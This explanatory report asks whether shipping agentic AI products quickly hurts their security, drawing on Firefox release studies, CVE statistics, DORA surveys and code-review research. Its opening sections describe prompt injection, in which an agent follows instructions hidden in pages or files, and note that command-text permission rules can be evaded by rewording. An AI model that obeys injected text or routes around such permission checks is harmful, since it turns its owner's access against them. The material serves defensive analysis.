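# Deployment speed and the security of AI agent products

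## What would count as a tradeoff between speed and security?

An agentic product is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email account. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads the code, edits files and runs programs until it considers the task done. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. OpenAI writes, in an account of its own use of Codex, that a human previously had to do this kind of work directly. The companies and volunteers behind these products release new versions weekly, sometimes daily. People have long asked whether releasing software quickly makes it less secure, and the same question applies to these products.

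A release is a version of the product that the developer delivers to users. In code review, someone other than the author inspects a change before it joins the product. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the product should prevent. An escaped vulnerability gets past review and testing and reaches users. A patch fixes a vulnerability only for users who install it. An N-day is a vulnerability that the vendor has fixed but that still affects users who haven't installed the patch. Developers usually announce a fix in a security advisory, a published notice that often includes the flaw's public identifier in the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue.

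Agentic products add two defences. Permission checks decide which actions run automatically, which need the user's approval and which are blocked. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network and programs that the agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI, the sandbox in Codex governs what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy governs when it must ask. Claude Code has a similar split. Its permission rules can allow, ask or deny, and any matching deny rule applies first, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrow permission. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules, not the model. But a rule about a command matches the command's text, and the same program can run if the command is written differently, so the documentation advises users who need a firm boundary to turn on the sandbox.

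These defences matter because of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a web page, file or message as instructions. A conventional program displays a hostile web page, but an agent may follow the page's instructions using whatever access its owner has granted. The permission checks and the sandbox then determine how much harm the agent can do, so details that would be trivial in other software can affect security. Before version 2.1.235 of Claude Code, for instance, one keystroke in the comment field of an approval prompt approved the action for the rest of the session. That keystroke now only closes the field.

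### Three kinds of speed

People who argue about "moving fast" often have different things in mind, and each can change while the others stay put.

Release cadence is how often a new version reaches users, regardless of how much code the team writes. Frequent releases help most clearly when a fix is ready, because users don't have to wait for the next major version to get it. For example, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how, in spring 2026, Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that an Anthropic model had found, and small releases just before and after it delivered further fixes. But frequent releases leave less time to test each version and give users more updates to install. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions to find the weakness that a patch fixed. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for the news site The Record, reports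 that Google's threat researchers see attackers getting better at using AI to scan patches in this way. This harms only people who have not yet updated, so frequent releases are a much better tradeoff for a product that updates itself.

Pace of change is how much code or functionality changes per week, however the team splits it into releases. A common measure is churn, the number of lines that developers add, change or delete over a period. If every change has some chance of containing a flaw, more changes mean more flaws, and reviewers with the same number of hours have less time for each change. The damage may not show at once, because attackers need time to learn new code (the "honeymoon effect"). But churn also includes repairs, deletions of neglected features, and redesigns that block a whole family of attacks. For example, Mozilla had received several reports of attacks that escaped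 the browser's sandbox by tampering with objects in its privileged process. Instead of fixing these one at a time, its engineers locked the objects by default. Avoiding that redesign to keep churn low would have left the route open. When Mozilla later set AI models to attack the browser, the logs showed many attempts at this route, and the new design defeated them.

Speed can also mean launch timing, or how soon a new capability reaches the public once a developer can build it. One company might give its agent access to email in January and update the feature twice a year, while another waits until December and then updates daily. The second has a faster cadence but a later launch. Launching early can expose users to attacks that nobody can defend against well. This is a serious worry for agents, because attackers can hide instructions in each new source of text. An early launch to a few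 hundred volunteers may instead improve security, by letting outside researchers examine the real product while little depends on it. Defences are also capabilities, so delaying them can reduce security. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, says the product's sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts while maintaining security. Holding the sandbox back for a year would have been slower and, if that description is right, less safe.

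"Slow down" could mean ship less often, write less code, or hold a feature back. A team that moved from daily to monthly releases and changed nothing else would mostly delay its own patches.

### How many flaws are open at once

Little's law shows how these effects can offset each other. It is a theorem about queues, proved by John Little in 1961, which states that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explained that it holds because an item in a queue is also waiting. The total time that all customers spend in a shop, divided by the length of the period, gives the average number present, and the same total divided by the number of customers gives the average visit. He also used the example of a wine cellar, where bottles come in, sit for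 some years and go out. This example suits software better because a cellar need never be empty.

Put vulnerabilities in place of bottles:

open vulnerabilities = escaped vulnerabilities per week × average vulnerability lifetime

Vulnerability lifetime is the time from a flaw's introduction to its fix. The number of flaws that escape review each week is the number of changes per week, times the share of changes with a flaw, times the share of those flaws that review misses. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, 2% of them are flawed, and review catches half of the flaws. Two flaws arrive each week and one escapes. If escaped flaws survive for 26 weeks on average, the product has an average of 26 open vulnerabilities at any time. The table varies these assumptions, which are hypothetical.

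| Team | Changes per week | Flawed changes | Caught in review | Escapes per week | Lifetime in weeks | Open vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | half | 1 | 26 | 26 |
| Twice the changes | 200 | 4 | half | 2 | 26 | 52 |
| Twice the changes, quicker fixes | 200 | 4 | half | 2 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Twice the changes, quicker fixes, weaker review | 200 | 4 | a quarter | 3 | 6.5 | 19.5 |

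Doubling the number of changes while keeping everything else the same doubles the number of open flaws. If the team also cuts the lifetime of a flaw to a quarter, the number of open flaws halves. Even if the faster pace then weakens review so that it catches only one flaw in four, the team still has fewer open flaws than it started with. With three flaws getting past review each week, this holds as long as the lifetime stays below about 8.7 weeks.

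Whether a cut from 26 weeks to 6.5 is plausible depends on where the 26 weeks went. A flaw's life includes the time before anyone notices it, the time to write a repair and the time to release the repair. Shipping daily shortens only the last of these. Suppose nine flaws in ten last two weeks and the tenth goes unnoticed for 242 weeks, so the average is 26 weeks. If the team fixes the first nine in one week instead of two, the average drops only to 25.1. A large cut would require finding the tenth flaw sooner. Mozilla's 2026 batch included one flaw that had been in Firefox for 15 years and another that had been there for 20. Faster releases would not have helped with either until the search for flaws improved.

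The formula has limits. As Little notes about his own theorem, it describes what happened over some period and does not forecast. It counts all flaws equally, regardless of severity. It treats a flaw as gone once the developer fixes it, though users who ignore updates remain exposed. The rate and the lifetime may also be connected in practice, as when a hasty patch introduces a new flaw. The formula is still useful because anyone who uses it to argue that speed is dangerous, or harmless, has to say which number changes and by how much.

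### Why counts of reported vulnerabilities mislead

Neither the escape rate nor the average lifetime is easy to observe. The public can see a list of advisories, but an advisory usually means a flaw is being fixed, so a longer list does not necessarily mean a less secure product. In the table, the starting team repairs about one vulnerability a week, while the fast team with quicker fixes repairs two and has half as many open. Counting advisories would make the fast team look twice as bad. The error would be larger during the transition, because to get from 26 open flaws down to 13 the team must publish 13 fixes on top of its usual number.

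Firefox is the clearest real case of security fixes rising because detection improved. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The increase came from using much better models to search old code, and Firefox was very probably safer at the end of that month than at the beginning.

Vulnerability counts have also risen across the industry, so an agentic product whose count doubled in 2026 did no worse than the background. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted about 2,500 CVEs of high or critical severity from 21 large software organizations in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. It attributes part of the rise to easier discovery and allows that more people may be looking. On the code-hosting site GitHub, reported vulnerabilities quadrupled in the first quarter of 2026 while the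 number of distinct reporters more than doubled, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig. The year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

These numbers have long depended partly on who was looking for flaws. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), written by maintainers of two large vulnerability databases who were tired of seeing people misuse the databases, describes a spike in one type of flaw in August 2008 that came from a single researcher. It also describes a pair of researchers who drove up the count for a single product from 2012. The paper calls this selection bias, meaning that the record reflects what people chose to examine. The effect has grown since then, because one team with a capable model can now do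 the work of many such pairs.

Their other three kinds of bias concern publication (not every finding becomes public), measurement (people misjudge severity) and what they called abstraction, meaning how many flaws share one identifier. Abstraction can change a count by a factor of a hundred. Mozilla put 316 bugs that its own staff had found in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers, and it notes that some browser makers assign no numbers to flaws they find themselves.

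The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, leave room for such differences. The organization with the most relevant scope, often the product's own supplier, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. The rules encourage disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when people outside the company need to act. Some agent products run on the vendor's servers and others on users' laptops. Under these rules, a flaw on the servers, which the vendor can fix without anyone's help, may leave no public trace, while the same mistake in a program on users' laptops gets an advisory.

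Under another CVE rule, which affects agents more directly, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A prompt injection filter seems to be such a technique, so a message worded to evade it might not lead to a CVE, whereas a hole in the sandbox should. If so, the public record will have the least coverage of prompt injection, the weakness most specific to agents.

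A count of flaws also leaves out how many people each flaw exposes and what an attacker gains from it. Twenty open flaws in a tool with a thousand users may matter less than one in an assistant with a million users and access to their email. Tripwire, a security vendor, complained that the press had used raw totals to name Android the "most vulnerable" product of 2016, after naming Apple's OS X in 2015 and Internet Explorer in 2014. All three were very widely used, and wide use by itself attracts people hunting for flaws.

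### What evidence would show a tradeoff

Under the formula, speed reduces security if a team that speeds up with the same tools and staff increases the product of escapes and lifetime. To test this, a study should record when each flaw entered the code. The year in a CVE number is not that date, because it reflects when someone reserved the number or disclosed or published the flaw. With introduction dates, a researcher can check whether flaws per change rise in busy periods, which would suggest that haste itself does harm, or whether only the total rises, as it would if developers made mistakes at the same rate across more changes. The study would also need a rough measure of how hard people were searching for flaws, and it should follow each flaw until users have the fix.

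Comparing companies gives weaker evidence than watching one product before and after a change of schedule, especially if something outside the team's control forced the change. Money and skill may make a team both fast and careful, so a finding that fast companies have fewer incidents would not show that a slow company could become safer by speeding up. Popularity biases the comparison the other way, because a successful product tends to attract both more contributors and more attackers.

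A team would show that speed and security can improve together if it raised its cadence or pace of change while escapes per change fell, or flaw lifetimes shortened, by enough to leave fewer flaws open. Running automated tests on every change might achieve this. A tradeoff could still remain, because even with the tests in place, one more day of review might catch a few more flaws. People who say that speed and security go together are often talking about adopting better methods, while those who call speed dangerous often mean hurrying with the methods they have. A team that slowed down, kept its tools and staff, and ended up with no fewer open flaws would refute the second group.

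## Does releasing more often make software less secure?

Until 2011, Mozilla published a major new version of the Firefox browser about once a year and fixed problems with small updates in between. Google was releasing new versions of Chrome much faster and winning over Firefox users, so in June 2011 Mozilla switched to a new major version every six weeks. Security specialists had reason to expect this to cause problems, because the US Department of Homeland Security had reviewed the principles of the Agile Manifesto, a founding text of fast, iterative development, and judged six of them bad for security and only two possibly good.

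In 2014, Clark, Collis and colleagues tested this question directly in *Moving Targets* by comparing two release lines of Firefox that Mozilla was maintaining side by side.

### Two lines of Firefox from the same code

Companies and schools that check software before installing it could not keep up with a new version of Firefox every six weeks, so Mozilla created the Extended Support Release for them. In January 2012 it made a copy of version 10, stopped adding features to that copy, and for about a year sent its users little except fixes for serious security flaws. It did the same with version 17 in November. Everyone else stayed on the rapid releases. Each extended-support version therefore started out identical to a rapid release, and afterwards the two differed mainly in how much Mozilla changed them.

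The average rapid release added about 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, so roughly a tenth of the browser changed every 42 days. Extended-support updates added about 4,700 lines on average, and most of the lines they added came from one unusually large update in April 2013.

Clark and colleagues reasoned that if so much new code were bad for security, each rapid release should have more flaws, most of them should be in code that Mozilla had just added, and people should find them sooner. To check, they matched Mozilla's security advisories with the US National Vulnerability Database and Mozilla's bug tracker, which gave them 617 security bugs disclosed between the switch and the release of version 20 in April 2013.

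The researchers sorted the flaws by the age of the code. A baseline flaw was already in version 4, the last one before the switch to faster releases. A regressive flaw first appeared in a later version and was disclosed only after Mozilla had replaced that version. A new flaw affected the version that was current when it was disclosed and no earlier one. For example, a flaw reported in version 13 that first appeared in version 10 was regressive.

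| | Rapid line | Extended-support line |
|---|---|---|
| What each update contained | features and fixes | almost only security fixes |
| Average lines added per update | 290,000 | 4,700 |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed in the same period | 465 | 420 |
| Of these, absent from the other line | 45 | 0 |

Freezing the code for a year protected extended-support users from 45 of 465 vulnerabilities. The other 420 were in code that the extended-support and rapid-release lines shared. On average, 75% of the flaws affecting a rapid release were baseline and 22% were regressive, so only about 3% were in code that was new when they came to light. Five of the 45 flaws found only in the rapid line were disclosed during the six weeks in which the faulty code first shipped.

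Disclosures did rise, from an average of 22 every six weeks in the two years before the switch to 30 afterwards. Clark and colleagues gave this little weight because the count ranged from zero to more than 70 per period, and because most of the flaws were in older code.

Mozilla shipped extended-support updates on the same days as rapid releases, so both groups of users received an update every six weeks, but the pace of code change differed by a factor of about sixty. Comparing the two lines therefore helps show whether a team gains much by leaving its code alone, rather than by releasing less often, and the table suggests that Mozilla gained little. Only the number of disclosures before and after June 2011 bears on release frequency, and that number rose by about a third.

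### The honeymoon effect

Clark and colleagues attributed their result to the time attackers need to learn a program. In earlier work, Clark and others had found that few vulnerabilities are discovered for a fairly long period after release, and that the rate rises later. They called this quiet period the honeymoon effect. Software engineers had long assumed instead that the easiest flaws in new code are found soon after release and that the rate then falls. A browser that changes by a tenth every six weeks keeps starting new honeymoon periods, and developers delete some of the flawed code before anyone has learned how to attack it. As further support, the paper cites an experiment in which students attacked a university's computer system and the inexperienced ones were at a disadvantage. It also concludes that reusing old, well-tried code may be worse for security than replacing it, because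 attackers already know the old code.

The security researcher Ozment had pointed out a problem with this idea: attackers who find one flaw look for similar ones elsewhere. Clark and colleagues answered that in a fast-changing program, the similar code may be gone by the time they look. That answer is weaker if flaws come in a few familiar types, because someone who knows a type can look for it in code they have never seen. Reports to Mozilla's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, suggested that they do. Two types of web flaw made up 70% of the reports.

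A larger problem with the data is that the new code was so recent. When the researchers stopped collecting data in April 2013, just after version 20 came out, the oldest rapid-release code was 22 months old, while some of the baseline code dated from before 2004. If flaws come to light at a steady rate and take five years on average to do so (a figure used only for illustration), people would by then have found about one in six of the flaws that Mozilla had introduced since the switch, and the study would have missed the rest. One would therefore expect new code to account for a small share of disclosures even if it was as flawed as the old code, or somewhat worse.

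The paper's figures also fit the honeymoon less well than its conclusion suggests. About 16% of the 617 flaws, or roughly 100, originated in rapid-release code. Researchers disclosed 41.5% of those while the version that introduced them was still current, and the paper calls the other 58.5% an "overwhelming majority". The short study period exaggerates the share of quick discoveries, because slow ones could not yet have happened. Still, dozens of flaws surfaced within six weeks of release. In the worst case, version 19, about 70% of the 35 flaws that originated there were disclosed around version 21, still only twelve weeks later.

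There are signs that the new code was worse in other ways. Almossawi, whose 2013 analysis of Firefox the paper cites, found that defect density stayed level from version 5 to version 9 and then doubled by version 12. Average disclosures per period also rose from 22 to 30, but the counts vary so much that the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error. That is compatible with no change and with a near doubling.

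A flaw exists from the day the product ships, so a longer honeymoon before anyone reports it means the flaw lasts longer. Users are safe during that period only if attackers learn new code as slowly as the people who report flaws to Mozilla. That was a reasonable assumption in 2014, but it is less reasonable now that AI models can search unfamiliar code cheaply.

The finding about old code is more reliable. Even if the rapid releases contained undiscovered flaws, most of the flaws found in 2012 were in code older than those releases, and a user who avoided new features was still exposed to nine-tenths of the disclosed flaws. The 15- and 20-year-old vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in 2026 are consistent with this.

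### How Mozilla kept up its quality

Firefox also provides evidence on how faster releases affected ordinary bugs, for which there are far more data than for vulnerabilities. In *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality*, Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014) compared crash reports and bug records from 2010 and 2011, roughly a year on either side of the switch. They divided each version's bug count by the days until the next release, because a version that stays in use longer collects more reports. Neither this rate nor the median number of crashes per day differed significantly between slow and rapid releases.

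Two results were less favorable. When the browser crashed, it did so after a median of 6 minutes of use instead of 11. Developers also fixed bugs faster but fixed a smaller proportion of them, leaving the harder ones for later versions. Khomh and colleagues asked six Mozilla employees about the findings, and two replied. One thought that other projects from around the time of Firefox 4 explained much of the change in crash times. The other blamed the merging of about 30 parallel branches of code into one.

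Testing changed more than the bug counts did. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues analyzed 312,502 runs of Firefox's 1,547 system tests from 2006 to 2012. Volunteers ran most of these by hand, following written steps such as visiting two sites and pressing the back button. After the switch to rapid releases, the median number of test runs per day rose from 51 to 127, but the tests covered much less. Testers ran almost 1,100 different test cases on Firefox 4, 270 on Firefox 5 and about 100 on Firefox 12. The number of testers fell even further, from 6,010 across the slow releases to 105 across the rapid ones, and Mozilla had to bring in contractors. A Mozilla quality engineer defended the change, saying the team had to "cut the fat" and concentrate on whatever was likely to break.

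Mozilla tested fewer things, with a sixtieth of the people, and users did not see more bugs. This was partly because versions came out often under "rapid release", but each one still took a long time to make. Code spent six weeks in each of three preliminary channels, so it took at least 18 weeks to reach the public. The results therefore don't show that Mozilla could write and ship code in six weeks without users seeing more bugs. By one estimate, about 100,000 people used the first channel, a million the second and ten million the third. Thousands of automated tests also ran on every change.

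In *Rapid releases and security*, a 2011 post on the blog Squarefree, Jesse Ruderman, a Mozilla developer who worked on security, judged Firefox's switch to rapid releases favourably overall. Developers no longer rushed half-finished features in before a yearly deadline. Security reviewers could spread their work out, and they met less resistance when they asked to hold a feature back, since missing a release now meant a six-week delay. Structural defences also reached users sooner. Before the switch, Mozilla had been the first browser maker to write a fix for a well-known leak of users' browsing history, but several competitors shipped theirs earlier because Firefox 4 took so long. Such defences often require changes too deep to add to an old version, which is a weakness of the extended-support approach.

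The same post describes a drawback. Mozilla kept reports of security bugs private until it had shipped a fix, but it put the fix into a public code repository so that volunteers could test it. The fix then normally took 12 to 18 weeks to reach users, and in that time an attacker could study it and work out the flaw. Ruderman proposed holding security fixes back and then sending them through the channels in three weeks. Some readers commented on users who do not update. One calculated from Mozilla's figures that 39% of users had the current version and 30% were still on version 3.6, though another pointed out that an update had only just gone out.

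Ruderman also gave crash figures in Squarefree's *Rapid releases and crashes*. There were 1.8 crashes per 100 daily users for the last of the old versions, 1.6 for Firefox 4, 1.4 for Firefox 5 and 1.6 for Firefox 6. Robert Kaiser, whose explanation of the figures Ruderman was passing on, warned in a comment that they were shaky.

The evidence for rapid release is weakest on the delivery of fixes. According to *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021), da Costa and colleagues compared 72,114 Firefox issue reports from before and after the switch to rapid release. They found that developers fixed issues faster after the switch but took longer to get the finished fixes to users. More frequent releases help little if a fix must first go through a long pipeline. This is why Mozilla has a faster route for urgent patches, which *Is It Safe to Uplift This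 Patch?* (2017) examines. That study also mentions a survey of 50 popular games on the Steam store, in which games with rapid releases had a higher proportion of urgent updates. Those games may have had more problems, or their developers may only have found it easier to release a fix.

### Libraries and newer browsers

Firefox is only one product, but *Faster Releases, Fewer Risks* (Shafin, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 Java projects, with 203,861 releases between them. The projects were chosen at random from Maven, a public archive of libraries that records every release. Libraries are components that other people wrote, and most modern programs are built on them. The study checked the libraries each project used for known vulnerabilities. Projects that released fewer than two versions a year averaged about 20 known vulnerabilities in their libraries, while those with more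 than ten releases a year consistently had fewer than five.

Projects that released faster tended to have fewer vulnerabilities. The correlation was −0.50, so release speed accounts for about a quarter of the variation. But the study counted only flaws in the libraries a project borrowed, not in the project's own code, where hurried work would show. Much of the difference may also come from maintenance, because an abandoned project releases nothing while researchers keep finding flaws in the old libraries it uses. The study can't show how a well-maintained project would fare if it released twice as often.

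*Chasing the Clock* (2025) also found that Maven libraries that release more often tend to fix their own vulnerabilities sooner. In *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (2023), packages that released more often dealt with vulnerable libraries faster, but the improvement stopped at about 0.25 releases a month, or one every four months. In the same study's survey of practitioners, 85% believed that packages with more releases respond faster, though one respondent cautioned that young packages release often "not to fix vulnerabilities but to change features". If the limit holds more widely, a product that already ships weekly would not respond to vulnerable libraries any faster by releasing more often.

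Browser makers have continued to release more often. Chrome moved from a six-week to a four-week cycle in 2021. In 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Plans Two-Week Release Schedule for Chrome*, Google began releasing weekly security updates to shorten the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. This change applied only to fixes, and it addresses the problem that Ruderman described. On September 8, 2026, Google began releasing a new major version every two weeks, starting with Chrome 153. Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* presents the two-week cycle as good for security and lists Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave among those adopting a similar pace.

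Google argues that releasing every two weeks puts fewer changes in each version, so developers can more easily find the cause when something breaks. It also keeps a slower line for organizations, with a new version every eight weeks. Help Net Security's *Google speeds up Chrome updates with new security-focused release cycle* notes that Google recommends the two-week line as the more secure one. Google is judging its own product, but it would have little reason to call its slower version less secure if it thought that version safer. Repeating the Firefox comparison on Chrome's two lines would be informative, but it would have to account for the surge in AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, which has raised the number of fixes everywhere in 2026 regardless of schedule.

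### The DORA surveys

The claim that speed and safety go together comes more from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) than from any study of browsers. DORA grew out of a 2013 survey of software teams and has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. Google sells cloud services and AI coding tools, and other vendors sponsor DORA's reports. For its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July of that year.

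DORA scores a team's software delivery on two scales, throughput and instability. Throughput combines how long a change takes to get from the code repository to users, how often the team deploys (puts a new version into use), and how long it takes to recover from a failed deployment. Instability combines the change fail rate, which is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, with the rework rate, which is the share that were unplanned and made only because of a problem in use. RedMonk, an analyst firm, describes the rework rate as a secondary proxy that DORA added later. The data are estimates by survey respondents. In 2025, 16% of them said their organization deployed several times a day, and 26% put their change fail rate between 8% and 16%.

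These metrics don't measure security. A flaw that lets an attacker quietly read files doesn't cause a failed deployment, so a team could leave it in place for years and still get a perfect score. An emergency patch for it may count as rework and make the team look less stable. DORA does ask about keeping information safe, but only as part of a broader question about how well the product is doing.

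The programme's best-known finding is that fast teams are also stable ones. Gene Kim, who worked on the 2013 survey, recalls in the 2025 report that deploying several times a day then seemed crazy to many people, and that reliability turned out to go with smaller and more frequent deployments. The 2025 report says outright that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. Its evidence is a sorting of respondents into seven types of team. Two of the types, with 20% of respondents each, do well on both scales. Another 15% are stable but slow, and 7% have low throughput and high instability. (Elsewhere the report cites this last group as an example of speed without stability, which contradicts its own description.)

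The sorting shows that a team can be both fast and stable. Because it compares different teams, it can't show whether a given team would lose stability by speeding up, so "myth" is too strong a word.

DORA's findings about AI come closer to testing the effect of speed alone, because AI tools make individual developers faster without necessarily changing anything else. In 2024, DORA estimated that for every 25% increase in AI adoption, throughput fell by 1.5% and instability rose by 7.2%. In 2025, people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput, better code quality and more time on valuable work, but they still reported higher instability. RedMonk (2025) called the continued link between AI and instability unfortunate. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget it was no surprise, since teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

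The researchers also tested an argument many fast teams make, that a higher failure rate does little harm if repairs are quick. If that were true, instability should do less damage among heavy users of AI, but they found no sign of this. Instability was still associated with poorer product performance and more burnout. These findings concern outages and rework, and a quick security fix may be worth more than a quick fix for a broken page, but they are a reason not to assume that fast repairs cancel out the errors.

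These are correlations from one point in time. DORA measured AI adoption by how much people rely on AI, how much they trust it and how readily they turn to it, then compared otherwise similar people. Developers who trust AI more may still differ in ways the survey missed. The results are also dated, because coding agents have become far more capable and more common since the survey. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode, where it works in the background with little supervision, and most of the AI use in the survey was chat and code completion.

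Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that developers who used AI merged 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) and that review took 91% longer. Various pages, such as *R0007/2026-03-20/C015* (2026), wrongly credit these much-quoted figures to the 2025 DORA report. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* presents the 98% as the company's own finding, from about two months before the DORA report appeared. The source matters because Faros collects data from its customers' systems while DORA surveys people, and their results differ. DORA found that throughput had risen, while Faros found that delivery by whole organizations had stayed flat.

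Faros has since reported more alarming results. In its 2026 data from 22,000 developers, production incidents per pull request rose 242.7%, while developers merged 16.2% more pull requests. Faros sells a product meant to help with this problem, and an incident is a breakdown in service that may have nothing to do with security. Still, the direction is the same as in DORA's surveys.

*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), DORA's main publication of the year, is a guide for managers with a calculator attached and contains no new survey. According to InfoQ (2026), the calculator's sample case assumes that the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, and counts the extra downtime as a loss of $344,000. DORA tells readers to put in their own numbers. At those rates, a team that went from 100 deployments to 200 would go from 5 failures to 12, and 5 of the 7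 extra failures would come from deploying twice as often.

According to the guide, most companies will go through a dip before they benefit from AI, partly because of a "verification tax". Developers have to check much more code, and they do not fully trust it. A developer may write code far faster with an assistant, but the code then piles up waiting for a manual security review. The team can then hire more reviewers, wait, or review less carefully.

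## Does lighter code review let more vulnerabilities through?

A team with a backlog of code to review can merge some changes without a review, require approval for every change but accept a quick glance, or send changes to whoever is free rather than to a colleague who understands security. Researchers measure these separately. Coverage is the share of changes that get a review. Participation is how many people take part in a review, how much they discuss and how fast they approve. Expertise is what the reviewers know about the code or about attacks.

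Most of the evidence comes from open-source projects between about 2011 and 2019, because these projects publish who reviewed each change and what the reviewers wrote. Vulnerabilities are rare, so several studies count ordinary bugs instead.

### Coverage

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied four releases of three programs: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each directory, they measured the share of changes that were reviewed and counted the defects of all kinds that developers fixed there in the six months after release. They accounted for the directory's size, its earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors.

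Directories with lower review coverage tended to have more defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. The headline figure is that a typical directory in Qt 5.0.0 with under 60% of its changes reviewed should have "at least one" defect, but the researchers rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so a prediction of 0.1 defects also counts as one.

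The link between review coverage and defects varied between Qt releases. In the raw counts for Qt 5.0.0, 18% of the directories with full coverage later had defects, compared with 23% of the others, a difference that could be chance. In Qt 5.1.0, the figures were 11% and 35%, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. But after the researchers allowed for the other factors, coverage was linked to defects in 5.0.0 and not in 5.1.0. Full coverage also didn't guarantee an absence of defects, since 222 of the 254 directories with defects in Qt 5.0.0 had a review on record for every change.

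The broadest study of code review and security is Thompson (2017), *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, a doctoral thesis that builds on a conference paper by Thompson and Wagner (2017), *A Large-Scale Study of Modern Code Review and Security*. The thesis covers 2,881 GitHub projects with 464,280 reported issues. Thompson labelled 1,097 issues by hand as security bugs or not, then trained a model on them to estimate what share of each project's issues concerned security. Thompson counted a pull request as unreviewed if the person who opened it also merged it and nobody commented.

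Projects with ten more unreviewed pull requests had 1.7% more security issues, after controlling for size, age, popularity and activity. Half of the projects had two or fewer unreviewed pull requests, so the difference for a typical project is tiny. A hundred more unreviewed pull requests would correspond to about 18% more security issues. The estimates for single projects are rough, because security issues made up only about 4.5% of all issues and the model's average error was about 1.4 percentage points when the true share was low. These errors partly cancel out over thousands of projects. A harder problem is that these counts, like counts of advisories, depend on how many people are looking for security problems.

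Thompson also tried to get closer to cause and effect by finding projects that adopted code review partway through their history. Among projects active from 2015 to mid-2017, 102 went from reviewing less than a quarter of their changes to reviewing between half and three-quarters, and another 42 rose to more than three-quarters. Thompson compared them with 1,576 projects that continued with little review. The table gives the number of security issues the statistical model predicts for the later period, based on how many the project had in the earlier period.

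| Security issues before | Still little review | Began reviewing 50–75% of changes | Began reviewing 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 11.7 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.7 | 21.1 | 27.4 |

Starting moderate review seems to have gone with fewer reported security issues in projects that had more than about 29 earlier issues, and with more in the others. The average project had about 13 earlier issues, so most projects had more reported issues after they started reviewing. Thompson doubts that review created flaws. Projects that start reviewing may attract more users and contributors, who report more issues, and the comparison group may have been losing activity. The results for the 42 heavy reviewers are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

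The evidence for review coverage consists of small effects, mostly but not always in the expected direction. None of these figures is evidence that requiring review would by itself remove most vulnerabilities.

### Participation

McIntosh and colleagues suspected that some reviews were only a formality. In directories where every change had been reviewed, they measured three signs of a weak review: only the author approved the change, nobody discussed it, or it was approved too quickly for anyone to have read the code at 200 lines an hour, a common recommended limit. They excluded VTK because it had too few of these directories.

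Lack of review discussion was associated with more defects in all three remaining releases. Self-approval was linked to defects only in Qt 5.0.0, where directories with at least 84% of changes self-approved were predicted to have five extra defects. Hasty review was linked to defects only in Qt 5.1.0.

The link between less discussion and more defects is more convincing than it may look, because difficult changes usually draw more discussion and are more likely to contain mistakes, which would tend to produce the opposite pattern. But a lack of discussion may also be a sign of neglect. In Qt, over 90% of changes went undiscussed in several directories that existed only to keep older programs working, and the researchers suggest that the team's attention had moved to newer features. Such code probably has other problems besides a lack of discussion.

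In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015) studied 28,127 Mozilla code reviews from 2013, tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the faulty lines. By this method, 54% of the reviews had missed a bug. That figure is probably too high, because Mozilla's tracker also holds feature requests, which the researchers could not separate from bugs. Reviewers missed fewer bugs when more people had commented. Together, the factors studied explained only about an eighth to a sixth of the variation in whether reviewers missed bugs, so most of the causes were not captured in the data.

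The evidence on whether having more reviewers reduces vulnerabilities is contradictory. Open-source developers often cite Linus's law, which holds that with enough eyes on the code, all bugs are shallow. Thompson describes a test of this idea by Meneely and others on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. They used records of 159,254 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities, and labelled a source file vulnerable if developers later fixed a published vulnerability in it. Files that more people had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size.

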